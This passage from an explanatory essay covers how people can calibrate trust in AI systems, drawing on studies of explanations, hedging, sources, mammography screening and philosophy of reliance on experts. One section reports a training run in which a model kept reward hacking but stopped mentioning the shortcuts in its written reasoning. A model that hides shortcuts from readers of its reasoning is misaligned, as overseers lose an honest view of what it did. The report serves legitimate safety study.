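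Warning people to trust AI less wouldn't fix this, and with a reliable system it could do harm. Suppose people follow every answer from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, and a warning makes them reject one answer in ten at random. Out of 1,000 answers, they would reject, on average, 5 wrong ones and 95 right ones.

The overall level of trust still matters when people's own judgment wouldn't improve on the system's output. Participants with the accurate lie detector would have done better to copy its verdicts. People should also rely less on a system that isn't reliable enough for the stakes.

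The causes of poor discrimination also differ. With the puzzles, participants could have checked an answer with a little arithmetic, and many did once they had an incentive to. With the multiple-choice and trivia questions, the models' internal confidence was a fairly good signal of whether an answer was right, but nobody showed it to the users. The people reading medical answers could not easily check them or see the model's confidence, and it is hard to say what they could have done better with only the text.

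## What brings trust closer to reliability

People in most of these experiments accepted wrong output nearly as often as right output, so a useful remedy has to help them tell the two apart. Researchers have tried explaining the AI's answers, making people think before they see its advice, showing its confidence, describing its weaknesses and adding sources. Several of these changes reduce over-reliance, but so would a label calling the AI unreliable, which wouldn't help people judge its answers.

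### Better judgment or general wariness

Suppose an AI is right 80 times in 100, and researchers compare two changes to the app, a blunt warning and links to sources.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accepted per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original app | 90% | 80% | 72 right, 16 wrong |
| With the warning | 76% | 60% | 61 right, 12 wrong |
| With sources | 90% | 60% | 72 right, 12 wrong |

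A study that measured only over-reliance would show the same benefit from both changes, because each reduces acceptance of wrong advice from 80 to 60 percent. But the warning makes people reject 11 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones.

Comparing the two acceptance rates helps, although the gap between them can mislead. With the warning it grows from 10 to 16 points, which looks like better judgment. Rates close to 100 percent have little room to differ, so the gap tends to widen when people accept less of everything. Psychologists correct for this with a measure called *d′* ("d prime"):

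$$d' = z(\text{share of right advice accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong advice accepted})$$

Here *z* converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes 1.28. The original app has a *d′* of 1.28 − 0.84, or 0.44. With the warning, *d′* is 0.45, so people became warier but hardly any better at judging. With sources, it is 1.03.

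To rule out that people just became warier of all advice, a study has to include enough right and wrong advice and report how much of each people accepted. Results are easiest to interpret when people accept less wrong advice and at least as much right advice. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, which used payments and feedback, had a result like this.

### Explanations

Explanations often just make an AI's answer more persuasive. They should help people judge the answer, because a bad answer needs bad reasons, which a reader might spot. But *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a paper on overseeing AI agents, reports that in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people accept more of the AI's recommendations whether or not they were correct, and the person and the AI did no better together.

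Explanations also increased people's reliance on a language model's answers, both right and wrong, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared its responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, so they could control whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

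Kim and colleagues review several possible reasons. People may not read an explanation closely, and may judge it by how fluent it is. They may trust a system more just because it offers explanations. Someone who doesn't know the subject can miss a mistake even when reading carefully.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make an answer easier to check. Their participants worked on mazes with an AI's help. Finding the exit of a large maze takes a while, but checking whether a path highlighted by the AI runs into a wall takes a few seconds. In a small maze, the highlighted path saves hardly any work. In the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile, a highlighted path through a large maze lowers *c*, the effort a check takes. A chatbot's paragraph about a rash usually doesn't, because the reader still has to look up the claims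 in it.

The type of explanation may matter for the same reason. Lumbroso cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which showing people similar examples improved their decisions, while showing how much each feature of the case had counted did not. Similar examples give people something to compare the case with. But Raees and Papangelis list three studies in which example-based explanations had no effect on appropriate reliance, so recommending them in general would be premature.

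### What a model's written reasoning leaves out

Kim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's explanation describes why the answer is correct, which may not be why the model gave it. Models that write out their reasoning before answering seem to improve on this by recording the steps they took. A reader could check this record for signs that the model guessed or cheated, provided the model writes such things down.

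Training can stop it from doing so. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage on this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which training had put pressure on the written reasoning. The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut, without doing the task as intended.

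Over the run, words associated with such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, so someone reading it would have thought the model was improving. But features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, there were about four times as many unmentioned ones at the end as at the beginning.

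In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is fairly good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them. One small run can't show how often released models leave out what drove their answers, but it shows that when developers have trained a model on how its reasoning looks, reasoning that mentions no shortcuts is weak evidence that the model took none.

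### Deciding before seeing the advice

An app can use designs called cognitive forcing to make explanations harder to skim. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three such designs with ordinary explanations. People had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion in one design, wait for it in another, and ask for it in the third.

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more, so forcing may do least for the users who are least inclined to check.

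Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can take considerable effort. Suppose the AI is right 95 times in 100, and deciding first adds 30 seconds to each decision but lets a user catch half of the errors. Over 100 decisions, she spends an extra 50 minutes to catch two or three errors, or about 20 minutes for each. That is worthwhile for catching missed tumours, but not for avoiding mediocre restaurants. The calculation also assumes that she never keeps a wrong first answer when the AI is right, but people in these experiments often do.

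Raees and Papangelis mention some designs that demand less of users, such as showing them only part of an explanation, so that they have to work out the rest, and letting them ask for a second opinion. They count second opinions among the interventions that improved reliance. A company might still hesitate to adopt any of this, since users who dislike being slowed down can switch to a chatbot that answers at once.

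### Confidence scores and hedged answers

A model could save its users effort by indicating which answers need checking. The simplest way is to show a number, but Raees and Papangelis report that displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance in one study. Ventura and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that the accuracy people observe while using a system often influences them more than any accuracy or confidence figure it displays.

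Expressing uncertainty in words may work better. In 2024, Kim, Liao and others published an experiment in which people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects.

Hedges are useful only if they appear on the answers that deserve doubt. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's confidence. At present, models typically sound confident even when their answers to the same question vary. Yona and colleagues propose training models to match their wording to their confidence, which they call faithful uncertainty. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably repeat its answer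 if asked again, and "I am uncertain" would mean that it might well contradict it.

Yona and colleagues argue that faithful hedging is a more realistic goal than eliminating errors. A model can hedge faithfully without having the correct answer, as long as the confidence it expresses matches its internal confidence. Hedging also keeps the correct answers that would be lost if the model declined to answer when uncertain.

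A hedge doesn't show whether the answer is wrong, though. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 60 plainly and 40 with a hedge, and 51 of the plain answers and 24 of the hedged ones are right. A user who checks every hedged answer catches 16 of the 25 errors. The other 9 come with no warning, even if every hedge matches the model's internal state exactly. The hedges are still useful, because checking 40 random answers would catch only 10 errors on average. But a model that perfectly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones would need only 25 hedges to flag every error.

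Yona and colleagues call the unmarked errors "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can remove them. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, it has no internal uncertainty to express. This is why poor discrimination, which is common in current models, limits how much any display of confidence can help.

Training a model to hedge is also difficult. Developers would have to show it examples of doubtful and confident answers, but the right examples depend on which questions the model can answer correctly, and this changes during training. If an example has it say "I don't know" to a question it can answer, it learns to hedge unnecessarily. The model could also learn to imitate the style of the doubtful examples, for instance by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name.

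Yona and colleagues say a model can attach its doubt to a single date or line of code instead of hedging the whole response. This is their reply to the possible objection that users prefer decisive answers. They would also like models to give the reason for a doubt. A user who reads "It depends on what you meant" can rephrase the question, and one who reads "I do not recall" can check another source.

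### Describing a system's weaknesses

A developer can also tell people in advance where a system fails. Ventura and colleagues tested this with their skin-lesion AI by giving each participant one of five introductions. The first group saw no example predictions. The second saw examples in which the AI was confident, the third saw examples in which it was doubtful, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the AI's prediction a lot.

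Showing a confident or a doubtful AI in the examples made no detectable difference. Learning about the weakness did affect how people rated individual predictions, mainly in comparison with the group that saw no examples. The researchers also checked how closely the ratings fitted six measures of the AI's record, and the two groups differed on three measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The groups' scores on a general trust questionnaire no longer differed after the researchers accounted for factors such as people's propensity to trust AI.

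The effect is weak, perhaps because the information was hard to use. A person looking at one photo can't tell whether the AI would have given a different answer if the photo had been taken from another angle. If she had learned from the introduction that the AI often fails on blurred photos, she could have looked for blur.

Showing people an AI system's errors can also discourage them from relying on it. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people debug an AI system. The exercise was meant to teach them when to rely on the system, but they relied on it less afterwards, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early on. Raees and Papangelis classify this result as "poor impression" and count it as negative.

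### Sources and contradictions

In the experiment with the fictional chatbot, Kim and colleagues found that links to sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. General wariness can't explain this pattern, because it would have reduced reliance on both. Explanations increased reliance on right answers more than sources did, but they also increased reliance on wrong ones.

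Sources help when people open them and find something relevant. In an earlier study of AI search that Kim and colleagues cite, participants rarely clicked on the links. Unopened links could even make a wrong answer look more credible. The sources may also be inaccurate or invented, and Kim and colleagues found both kinds in their own studies. Even a genuine source can be out of date, like the old news story about Sweden and NATO that Copilot cited accurately. Opening it would have confirmed the mistake unless the reader noticed the date.

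In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. Before that experiment, they watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. One said "I don't trust it as much" because it did not answer simple questions consistently.

This finding is less secure than the one about sources. The contradictions arose naturally in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. If the finding holds, a model that writes more coherent explanations without making fewer errors will remove one of the few signs of error that lay readers notice. An app could counter this by comparing several responses to the same question and highlighting where they disagree. Kim and colleagues recommend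 highlighting inconsistencies, after testing with users.

### Learning from experience

Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that using an AI system for 15 cases made participants' trust better calibrated, although they had expected it to. The participants never found out the correct diagnoses. They could notice when the AI's scores and highlighted areas seemed to conflict, but not whether its verdict was right, so they had little to learn from. Fifteen cases is also very few, since a system that is wrong one time in ten would make only one or two errors in that time.

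The researchers nonetheless conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Which of five sets of cases people saw explained about 31 percent of the variation in how far their trust ratings were from the AI's record, while the introduction explained about 3 percent. Part of this difference arises because the AI's record differed between the sets. Someone who rates every prediction at 70 will look well calibrated on a set where the AI is right 70 percent of the time, and badly calibrated on one where it is right half the time. The set of cases explained 6.4 percent of the variation in the ratings themselves and the introduction explained 5.4 percent, so the two were about equally important there.

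Feedback should help most when errors follow a pattern that users can recognise. Suppose one chatbot gets every question about Scottish tenancy law wrong and nearly everything else right. A letting agent who learns the correct answers will soon start checking what it tells her about Scottish tenancies. A second chatbot makes just as many errors, but at random across all topics. The agent can learn its error rate but not which answers to doubt, however long she uses it. Delayed feedback makes learning harder in both cases, since a tenant may not dispute a notice period until months after the agent asked about it.

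An update to an AI system can make what a user has learned about its errors out of date, and the more firmly she learned the old pattern, the longer she may take to drop it. She needs to know which kinds of question the new version gets wrong that the old one got right, so a notice that it is "more accurate" would not help her. A developer could identify those kinds of question by running both versions on the same test.

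Raees and Papangelis note that most researchers measure reliance in single interactions and seldom follow people as the system's performance and their reliance on it change.

### How often the remedies work

In their review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis count seven in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. This tally is a rough guide at best, because a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one and a study can appear in more than one group. The study by Buçinca and colleagues, for example, is listed as positive for cognitive forcing and as null for explanations based on examples.

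When Raees and Papangelis list the five negative results by type, most are circumstances or traits, such as how difficult the task was or how much people knew about the subject, rather than remedies that backfired. A hard task, for example, may well make people rely on AI inappropriately. The positive list consists mainly of designs that make people think harder or give them another opinion, along with explanations that set out a logical argument.

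Raees and Papangelis also complain that researchers pay too little attention to under-reliance. Thirteen of the studies reported an over-reliance rate, and only eight reported an under-reliance rate. Some of the others used relative AI reliance, which also shows when people reject correct advice. If a study reported only over-reliance, an improvement could mean that people had learned to spot errors or merely that they had started ignoring the AI.

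## Whether reliability alone can justify believing an opaque system

Better links and hedges can help a user decide which answers to check, but they don't show her what happens inside a neural network. A radiologist may know that a program catches most breast cancers and still not know why it gave a particular scan a high score. Philosophers disagree about whether the program's record can justify her belief in the score.

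### Opacity and the doubt it raises

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) defines opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if she doesn't know everything in it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque to her if she could never know all of this, given her nature. A tax program may be opaque to an accountant until she has read its code. A process with trillions of steps is essentially opaque to every human being, because nobody lives long enough to go through them all.

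San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which fits neural networks well. For example, OpenAI's researchers traced a small circuit for matching quotation marks, and that circuit is far less opaque than the rest of the model.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two reasons a person may not know the steps a computer took to reach a result. She may have no access to them, for example because the computer discards each one as it goes, or she may have access but not enough time to check them all. Both reasons apply to someone using a neural network through a website, but only the second applies to its developers. If believing a result required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe a computer's weather forecast.

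### Reliability as a justification

Reliabilism avoids this conclusion by dropping the requirement to check the steps. In the version philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. Getting a good cup from a reliable machine makes the next cup more likely to be good, unlike getting a good cup from a bad machine by luck.

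Durán and Formanek argue that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, a view they call computational reliabilism. The evidence for the simulation's reliability has to come from outside the calculation, because nobody can follow the steps inside it.

Some of the evidence that a system is reliable comes from verification, which checks that a program correctly solves the equations its designers chose, and from validation, which checks its results against measurements. The designers of a neural network don't start from equations that describe its task, so they have to rely mostly on validation rather than verification.

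Researchers can also check whether models built in different ways agree, which Durán and Formanek call robustness analysis. They describe two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and their contacts and one of regions linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional model predicted that a 5 to 10 percent larger share of the population would fall ill. That is a reason to trust the predicted timing more than the predicted size of the epidemic. Agreement is weaker evidence when models share sources. For example, two chatbots trained on much the same web pages can easily repeat the same mistake.

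A technique's history of success and failure counts too. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) mentions the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients radiation overdoses, as a failure that changed how programmers work. Durán and Formanek consider expert judgment fairly weak evidence on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. It matters more in fields such as climate science, where researchers have too little data to validate every simulation.

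Durán extends the account to machine learning and adds indicators that depend less on performance. He asks whether a system builds in what scientists know about its subject, and whether its results survive debate and further testing. For example, BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19 symptoms. It drew on known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs, which Durán counts in its favour. Other researchers then warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against other viruses, and the team accepted limits on when its result applied.

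Durán thinks high accuracy is not enough for reliability. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to distinguish people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted of a crime from everyone else, and it reached an AUROC of 0.95. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original network had learned some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán argues that the network's accuracy still gives nobody a reason to believe that a stranger is a criminal, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that don't show in a face.

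The conclusion is right, but a plain reliabilist can reach it too, because the test covered only sorting these photos, which is a different task from identifying criminals in the street. It is harder to say whether a system that kept getting things right on new and varied cases would also need a theory behind it. If reliability means being right most of the time, theory and debate can be evidence of reliability but not part of it. Durán accepts that researchers can believe the output of a system with no theory built in, once trials have tested it and it fits with what else they know.

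### What medicine accepts without an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism remains uncertain. Doctors' own judgment is also opaque, since a specialist often can't say exactly how she weighed a patient's age against his other illnesses.

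Plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing matters more than explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice", and would use each system only for tasks on which it has passed such tests.

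This argument depends on AI systems being tested the way drugs are. Most get an easier test, in which researchers compare their outputs with known answers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that was much closer to a drug trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other group, an AI program scored each scan for risk. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest score and one read the rest, with the program's help in spotting suspicious areas.

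The detection figures in the table come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis that also reports a 44 percent fall in the radiologists' reading workload.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

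The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. This narrowly met the researchers' goal of ruling out an increase of 20 percent or more.

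The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have gone undetected until the next round, and screening is meant to find those early. Others might never have harmed the women who had them. Sensitivity rises in both cases, and Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

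The trial justifies believing that this combination of program and radiologists finds more cancers than two radiologists do, with no more false alarms and much less reading. Nobody had to understand how the network arrived at its scores, which supports London's view. But radiologists still read every scan, so the trial doesn't justify relying on the program alone.

### Why some researchers want models they can follow

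London's warning applies where simpler models are less accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that simpler models are often just as accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as a person's age or number of convictions. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its owner keeps the formula secret. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. A judge can read those rules and see that they ignore how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know that.

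Understanding a model can also help make it more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they found problems in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

This is a strong case for simple models in courts and credit scoring. It is weaker for scans and ordinary language, where nobody has found a three-rule model that works. Rudin believes that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but those models would still be far less interpretable than a short list of rules.

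Rudin objects to the alternative of keeping the black box and adding a second model to explain it. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and one that matches it in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10. Even a good match can mislead people about which factors the black box uses. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, only factors such as age and criminal history that are correlated with it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together. That may be true, but the experiments on explanations described earlier had mixed results.

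The best evidence that transparency matters for belief comes from work by Caruana and colleagues on predicting deaths from pneumonia. A neural network gave patients with asthma a low risk of dying. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

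Validation on past records would not have revealed the danger, because the survival rates in those records reflect the intensive care that patients with asthma received. Testing for it directly would mean withholding that care, which no hospital should do. But someone who can see that asthma lowers the score will ask why. Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model whose treatment of asthma they could see and correct. London replies that the network's predictions were correct about what its data could show, and that the mistake would be to use them for a different decision. That is true, but reading the model was an easy way to discover that the data did not fit the decision.

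Transparency can mean several things, and a person may need only one of them. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes between knowing the algorithm a system follows as a whole, knowing how programmers wrote it in code, and knowing how it ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. A neural network's developers know the code well but very little about the algorithm that training produced.

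A defendant with a high COMPAS score may care most about the particular run that produced it. People enter the data by hand, and if they get 1 percent of entries wrong, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. To catch a mistake, the defendant needs to see the entries but doesn't need to know the formula.

Many people also think institutions owe reasons to those affected by their decisions, so that those people can contest the decisions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation provides for people subject to certain automated decisions to get human intervention, an explanation and a chance to challenge the result. In an example that Hatherley quotes, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. She can dispute the figure or argue that income is a poor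 basis for the decision. The bank can check its explanation by running the model again with the higher income, so it can give her an accurate explanation without understanding how the model works.

### The clairvoyant with no reason to trust himself

Reliabilism has trouble with people who are reliable without having any reason to think so. In a 1980 example by the philosopher Laurence BonJour, a man called Norman is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the president is in New York. A reliable process produced this belief, but it doesn't seem justified. Someone who installs an unknown medical app and believes its first diagnosis is in much the same position, even if the app is excellent.

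Durán and Formanek's account can answer this by requiring reasons for thinking the system is reliable. A researcher can rely on a simulation without checking its steps, but if she thinks some procedure shows it to be reliable, she has to be able to say why. Norman and the app user can't do this, but a hospital can point to the Swedish trial. This requirement departs from Goldman, who did not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán's 2025 definition is closer to Goldman's view. Taken literally, it would count the app user's belief as justified, because it requires only that the algorithm be reliable.

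If believing a system requires reasons, those reasons may need support too. The evidence that a simulation is reliable may depend on other software, such as a random number generator, whose output may not be random. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of support ends. But the same problem arises for a thermometer or a proof checked by hand, so it is hardly a reason to reject AI in particular. In practice, a researcher can stop when she has no specific reason to doubt the next link.

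### Which process has to be reliable

The generality problem, raised earlier as the question of which cases to count, also affects the hospital's reasons. A single reading could be an example of AI-supported screening, of AI-supported screening of women over 60, or of the reading of one scan on one day. The narrowest description covers only one reading, so its success rate is either 0 or 100 percent. Reliabilism has no rule for choosing which description determines whether the belief is justified.

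Testing different groups can help show which reliability result applies to a given case. In the Swedish trial, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, so a woman of 65 with dense breasts has some reason to apply the overall result to herself. The gain did not extend to in-situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue, so a claim about all breast cancers would be too broad.

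A system's reliability can also depend on where it is used. Durán mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched, or nearly matched, those of local doctors. The doctors weren't necessarily right, but the mismatch was a good reason not to rely on the system's American record there.

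A sensible rule is to estimate reliability from the narrowest group that has enough data and that differs from the rest in a way likely to matter. This rule doesn't identify a single correct process behind a belief, but a reliabilist could accept that there isn't one. On that view, evidence about a broad group can justify a belief until better evidence about a narrower group replaces it. Transparent models have the same problem, because the accuracy of Rudin's three rules is also an average over many defendants who differ in other ways.

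### When the system and the doctor disagree

Hatherley doubts that a doctor can use reliability to decide what to do when a system contradicts her. She should follow whichever of them is more reliable, but often nobody knows which that is. She also can't question the system as she would a colleague, who might point out a symptom she had missed.

Knowing exactly how reliable each of them is would often not settle much. Suppose the system is right in 92 percent of yes/no cases and the doctor in 90 percent, and their errors are independent. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the system is

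$$\frac{0.92 \times 0.10}{0.92 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.08} \approx 0.56$$

The system is therefore right in only 56 percent of their disagreements, even though it is right in 92 percent of all cases. If it were right in 97 percent of all cases, it would be right in 78 percent of the disagreements.

A reliabilist can therefore say that neither answer is well justified and that the doctor should look for more evidence. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how Norway's breast screening programme handles disagreements between radiologists. If either of the two radiologists finds anything suspicious, the scan is discussed at a meeting to decide whether to call the woman back. A high score from a program could lead to the same discussion, without anyone first having to decide whether the program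 is better than the radiologist. When there is no time to gather more evidence, the harm each mistake could cause should matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

Hatherley's objection is more troubling for anyone who assumes that a reliable system will make its users reliable. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed patients from written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial is limited evidence about today's models but, as with the lie detector, the system's accuracy did not carry over to its users. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against the charge that prioritizing it is a "lethal prejudice". If doctors could tell from a system's reasoning when to defer to it, a slightly less accurate system might produce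 better diagnoses. Further trials are needed to find out whether doctors can do this.

### When the tested version is no longer in use

The Swedish trial tested version 1.7 of a commercial program called Transpara. Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, about a year before the trial's final results came out. Larsen and colleagues ran both versions on 117,709 scans taken in Norway from 2009 to 2018. The program gives each scan a score from 1 to 10, and in the Swedish trial only scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists.

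| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for all cancers | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Cancers found at screening that scored 10 (of 737) | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers that scored 10 (of 200) | 90 | 89 |
| All scans that scored 10 | 11,963 | 12,605 |

The new version was better overall, but 11 of the cancers found at screening lost their score of 10. The number of interval cancers with a 10 was nearly the same for both versions, even though 23 of these cancers gained a 10 and 24 lost it. Under the trial's rules, a scan that lost its 10 would go to one radiologist instead of two. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the net benefit in practice is unknown, partly because the new version also gives a 10 to more scans overall.

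Strictly speaking, the trial justifies beliefs only about the version it tested, which many clinics may no longer be using. It is still some evidence about the successor, because a version that does better on the old scans will probably do at least as well in screening. But the scans can't show how radiologists respond to the new scores.

Clinics could repeat this kind of comparison after every update they know about. After an unannounced update, a radiologist who trusts the program because of the trial is rather like Norman. The new version may well be reliable, but her reasons for believing it come from a trial of the old version.

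### What belief requires and what institutions owe

The two sides disagree less about belief than they appear to. Reliability can justify believing an opaque system when someone has good evidence that the system is reliable for the task, people and version in question. Understanding the system is one source of such evidence. It is especially valuable when a direct test would be unethical, as with the asthma patients, and adds less when there has been a good trial.

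The argument over COMPAS is mostly about accountability. If COMPAS and the three rules are equally accurate, a judge has equally good grounds for believing either prediction. But a defendant whose file lists three convictions when she has only one needs to know that the number affects the prediction before she can see why she should correct it. She might also object that a court shouldn't keep her in jail for being young, and a more accurate prediction would not answer that objection.

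A woman called back after a mammogram has less need to contest the program's output, because further tests will check whether she has cancer. If the program gives another woman's scan a low score and doctors find cancer a year later, she may want to know which version the hospital used and why only one radiologist read the scan. The hospital can record both without understanding how the network works.

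Blackman reviewed the arguments for requiring explanations in medicine and found a compelling case against opaque AI systems that act autonomously, but not against all opaque medical AI. When a doctor makes the final decision, the patient at least has someone accountable for it.

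## Depending on AI as one depends on experts or instruments

When a doctor makes the final decision, the patient usually takes the doctor's word for it. The doctor may be relying on a program and on other people's trial of it. Neither the patient nor the doctor could check all the evidence. Philosophers use the term "epistemic dependence" for believing something based on another's knowledge or processing that one cannot check oneself. People depended on experts and instruments in this way long before neural networks, and philosophers have argued for decades about when it is reasonable.

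### Believing without having the evidence

Suppose a patient believes that her irregular heartbeat is harmless because a cardiologist told her so. She couldn't do the tests herself and might not understand the results. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that such a belief can still be rational. The cardiologist has good reasons for it, and the patient has good reasons to think so. According to Hardwig, this gives the patient good reasons for the belief itself. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

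Hardwig finds these reasons peculiar because he thinks they are not evidence that the heartbeat is harmless. The medical case is no stronger after the patient hears about the cardiologist's tests. And a chain of people relying on each other has to end with someone who has the evidence. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* objects that a good reason to believe an expert is itself evidence. That seems right for a patient deciding how much to worry, since she should adjust her estimate of the chance of a heart problem when she hears the cardiologist's opinion. But most of Hardwig's argument still holds, because the patient's reasons depend on the cardiologist having better ones.

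The patient could think for herself, but Hardwig expects that she would usually end up with a cruder and less tested belief. If she asks other doctors about the cardiologist, she is relying on more experts. He concludes that she can't rationally overrule someone she recognises as an expert unless she has grounds to suspect bias, dishonesty or a cover-up for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to her than to another cardiologist, who could examine the argument itself.

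Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. So either a person can know a result without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

In a second paper, from 1991, Hardwig added that a physicist's grounds for believing a number a colleague reports include the colleague's honesty, competence and care. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, quotes him as saying that science has "no alternative to trust, including trust in the character of its members". Hardwig also argued that fear of punishment cannot replace this trust, because penalties for fraud are often missing or ineffective (Miller and Freiman, *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*).

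Kappel argues that a person can gain knowledge by trusting a colleague, even without evidence that the colleague is trustworthy, as long as the person trusts selectively and stops when there are warning signs. This condition is demanding for users of AI, who accepted wrong output nearly as often as right output in most of the experiments described earlier.

### How a novice can choose between experts

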